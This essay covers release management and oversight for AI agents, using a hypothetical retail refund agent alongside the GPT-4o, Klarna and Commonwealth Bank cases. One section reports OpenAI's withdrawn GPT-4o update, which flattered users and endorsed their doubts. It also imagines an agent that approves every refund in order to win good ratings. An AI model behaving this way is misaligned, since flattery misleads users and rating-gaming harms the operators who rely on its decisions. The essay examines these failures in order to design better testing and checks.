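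Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management is strongly correlated with better availability, meaning that systems work when people need them. But Forrester found no benefit from sending every change to a board regardless of its risk. DORA also recommends extra scrutiny for risky changes, so the two sources disagree less than they seem to. For other changes, DORA recommends automated tests and approval by a colleague of the person who made the change, recorded in the software the team already uses. An investigator can then see who approved a change, and the team doesn't have to wait for a meeting.

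AI puts more pressure on these checks because engineers can now produce changes faster. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, found that greater AI use was associated with both faster delivery and more failed or repaired releases. In the 2024 survey, AI use was associated with slightly slower delivery, so companies had apparently learned to work faster with AI but not more reliably. The 2025 report also tested whether heavy AI use reduced the harm from unstable releases, for example by letting teams repair them sooner, and found no evidence that it did.

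The 2025 survey is already dated in one respect, since 61% of respondents said they never used AI agents that work on their own. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) provides more recent evidence from over 22 million automated build and test runs in August 2026. The success rate on main versions had recovered from a five-year low, but most teams were not delivering correspondingly faster because reviewing and integrating changes had not become as easy as starting them. Confident Commit is a newsletter owned by CircleCI, which sells tools for this work.

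DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the time developers spend checking AI-generated code a "verification tax" and warns that testing and approval must grow with the volume of changes. Its sample calculation assumes that failed changes rise from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime, according to InfoQ (2026). When Spotify's engineers more than doubled the number of changes they merged each month, the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

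### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Checks are of little use if a company overrules them whenever its preferred metrics look good. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

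OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the update.

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began fully restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had combined this signal with several other changes that had each looked beneficial on its own.

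A retailer could easily make the same mistake, because customers like getting refunds. An agent that approved every request would earn excellent ratings in a trial but lose money on every invalid claim. The trial therefore needs a measure that doesn't improve just because customers are pleased, such as the share of refunds that break the policy. If the retailer plans to release several changes together, it should also test them together.

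More time alone might not have helped OpenAI, since its testers had no test for the problem. They also lacked the authority to stop the launch until someone had investigated their doubts. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such behaviour even when user trials look good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. If a retailer's provider releases an update without notice, the retailer's agent may start making different decisions even though its own staff changed nothing. The retailer should therefore run its test cases every night as well as before each release.

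### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Companies can also move too fast by cutting the staff who handle what the AI can't. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing a scheme that let people log in and answer customers remotely. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski considered it critical to tell customers they could always reach a person.

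This was only a partial reversal. Klarna still did not replace most employees who left, and the people in the trial were meant to take over from human agents it already paid through outside firms. The company remained committed to AI and gave no figures on how much quality had fallen.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more clearly. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, but the next month it withdrew the cuts and apologised. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It also confirmed the error to Information Age.

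The bank had said that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff reported rising workloads, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The Finance Sector Union had taken the dispute to a workplace tribunal. The bank did not say whether it accepted the union's account of the calls, so the case is evidence that the bank misjudged its staffing needs, but not necessarily that the voice bot worked poorly.

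Both companies could have kept their staff until they had measured how many customers still needed their help. For the refund agent, that would mean keeping the service desk's nine places in the rota until handovers had stayed lower for several months, including the rush of returns after Christmas. The company could still introduce the agent on schedule, though the savings would come later.

### When records speed up repairs

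The same records that let a company explain an error can also help its engineers fix it. *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, published in July 2026, gives the most detailed example from customer service. It describes an agent for a financial platform that answers questions by choosing from help articles. The agent's traces showed at which steps it missed the right article. In an early test, the search included the right article among the first 50 results in 97% of cases, but the component that ranked those results put it first in only 56%. The language model then picked the right article in 81%.

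Without the traces, the team might have started by buying a better model. When it tried replacing the open model Qwen3.5-27B with GPT-4o, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. It retrained the ranking component instead, and later the model that made the final choice. On 200 conversations that the team had kept out of training, the results were:

| Version | Conversations handled correctly |
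|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% |
| Better ranking | 88.5% |
| Better final choice | 90.5% |
| Both | 92.5% |

The team tested prompt edits by replaying saved cases with the same search results, so that only the prompt could affect the outcome. It checked which answers each edit broke and which it fixed. Over three rounds, the share of conversations handled correctly rose from 79.0% to 83.5%, with no gain in the last round.

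After launch, reviewers judged the agent right in 89.52% of 1,508 conversations, compared with 79.00% for an older system. Customers had reached the two systems by different routes, so they may have asked different questions. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* did not measure how much time the traces saved, and a gain from 86.5% to 88.5% is only four conversations. Still, the team probably could not have located the ranking fault so precisely without the traces.

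Handovers can supply test cases too. When the financial platform's agent passes a customer to an employee, the employee can mark which article would have answered the question. The retailer's returns staff already record whether the agent would have got a case right, so 500 daily handovers could provide many labelled cases with little extra work. But these cases would over-represent difficult requests, so the retailer would still need ordinary conversations from its random sample.

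### Gates, canaries and rollback

Most of the refund agent's tests can run without a person. An automated release gate replays the 1,000 past cases whenever someone changes the prompt, the policy text, a tool or the model. The retailer could set the gate to stop a version if it:

- pays more than the limit, or pays the wrong person, in even one case
- does significantly worse than the current version, or one from several months ago
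- fails a case about a known fault, such as a split delivery, that an earlier version had fixed
- hands over far more or far fewer conversations than before.

A version that passes can go to a small share of customers first, which is called a canary release. The company compares the new version's results with the old version's and extends the new one to everyone only if nothing looks wrong.

The share matters. Consider again the mistyped policy that led to 18 wrong refusals a day, while the agent correctly refused eight other customers as too late. The retailer can count refusals automatically, without reviewing any conversations, and would see them rise from 8 to 26 a day if everyone got the new version. For an 80% chance of noticing a rise on that scale, it would have to wait roughly this long:

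| Customers who get the new version | Wrong refusals a day | Time to notice | Customers wrongly refused by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | A week | 6 |
| 50% | 9 | Two days | 18 |
| All, without a comparison | 18 | Ten days, in the earlier example | 180 |

The smaller canary protects more customers but takes longer. Neither size would reliably detect a rise in the overall error rate from 1% to 1.5% within a week, so a canary mainly protects against large faults. It also can't test every change. If the return period changes on 1 December, for example, the retailer can't apply the old rule to half its customers for another two days.

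If the canary goes badly, the retailer needs to restore the old version quickly. Rolling back a prompt or policy text can take minutes if the retailer has kept the previous version. Rolling back a model is harder because the provider may have withdrawn the old one. Conversations already under way may also need to finish on the version they started with. Rollback doesn't reverse decisions already made, so the retailer still has to find and compensate the customers whom the new version refused.

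Software can write much of the documentation as well. Each release contains the prompt, the policy version, the list of tools and their limits, the model's name and the test results, and the approval system records who approved it and when. A program can copy this into the agent's file and highlight what has changed. A person then has to add only the reason for the change and any new risk. Generated entries are also more likely than entries typed from memory to match the running version.

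### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices have dealt with a harder version of this problem. A manufacturer in the United States may need the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) permission before it significantly changes a device, which makes frequent updates to AI software impractical. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve some future changes together with the device, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts, which a retailer could adapt without asking any regulator:

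| Part of the plan | What it contains | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the manufacturer expects to make | New return periods of 14 to 60 days |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and release them | A second person checks the text, and the version passes the gate |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks, and how it will reduce the risks | Wrong refusals; a daily count of refusals as too late |

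Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol. Changes outside the plan go through the usual process.

The EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems use a similar idea. If a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its purpose, it counts as a substantial modification and requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after launch, the Act exempts changes that the provider defined in advance and included in its technical documentation.

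Planning ahead moves the slow work to a time when nobody is waiting for a release. But people can also use it to justify vague plans. A plan for "improvements to the prompt" would cover almost any change to it, so approving the plan would mean very little. A useful plan sets limits that a program or a colleague can check, like the 14 to 60 days in the example.

### Sorting the refund agent's changes

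With these methods, the retailer can reserve its slowest checks for the changes that need them. Its tiers might look like this:

| Tier | Examples | Who approves | Checks | Time to full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Withdraw the refund tool; lower a limit; restore the last version | Duty manager, with a review the next day | None beforehand | Minutes |
| Low | New greeting; clearer wording for delivery times | One colleague | Automated gate | Same day |
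| Medium | New instruction on refunds; new version of the returns policy | One colleague and Ruth Keller, the head of returns | Gate, new test cases and, where possible, a two-day canary | Three or four days |
| High | New model; new tool; higher spending limit | Keller and the owner of that area | Repeated runs, expert testers and a longer canary | Two or three weeks |
| New purpose | Decisions on who may pay in instalments | Directors, with legal advice | New risk assessment and any high-risk duties | Months |

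The tier depends on how a change could affect customers, not on its length. Even low-tier changes have to pass the whole gate, because a new greeting can affect refunds. If the replay shows more altered refund decisions than chance would explain, the change moves up a tier.

Emergency changes can skip the tests because they only take powers away from the agent or restore a version that has already passed. They can still do harm. For example, withdrawing the refund tool may overload the service desk. A quick review the next day also discourages managers from labelling ordinary changes as emergencies.

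Some work in the upper tiers will stay slow. To show with 95% confidence that a serious error occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, the retailer needs about 30,000 conversations without that error, which is 15 days of all its traffic. Well-chosen test cases can reveal such an error sooner, but they can't establish how rare it is. Expert testers need time to notice behaviour that nobody thought to measure. The retailer also has to recheck the agent's confidence estimates when it adopts a new model.

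The retailer doesn't always control the timetable either. If its provider gives 30 days' notice before withdrawing a model, Baird has time for a high-tier release. With only a week's notice, he would have to launch a replacement that his colleagues had barely tested or send refund requests to staff until the tests were finished.
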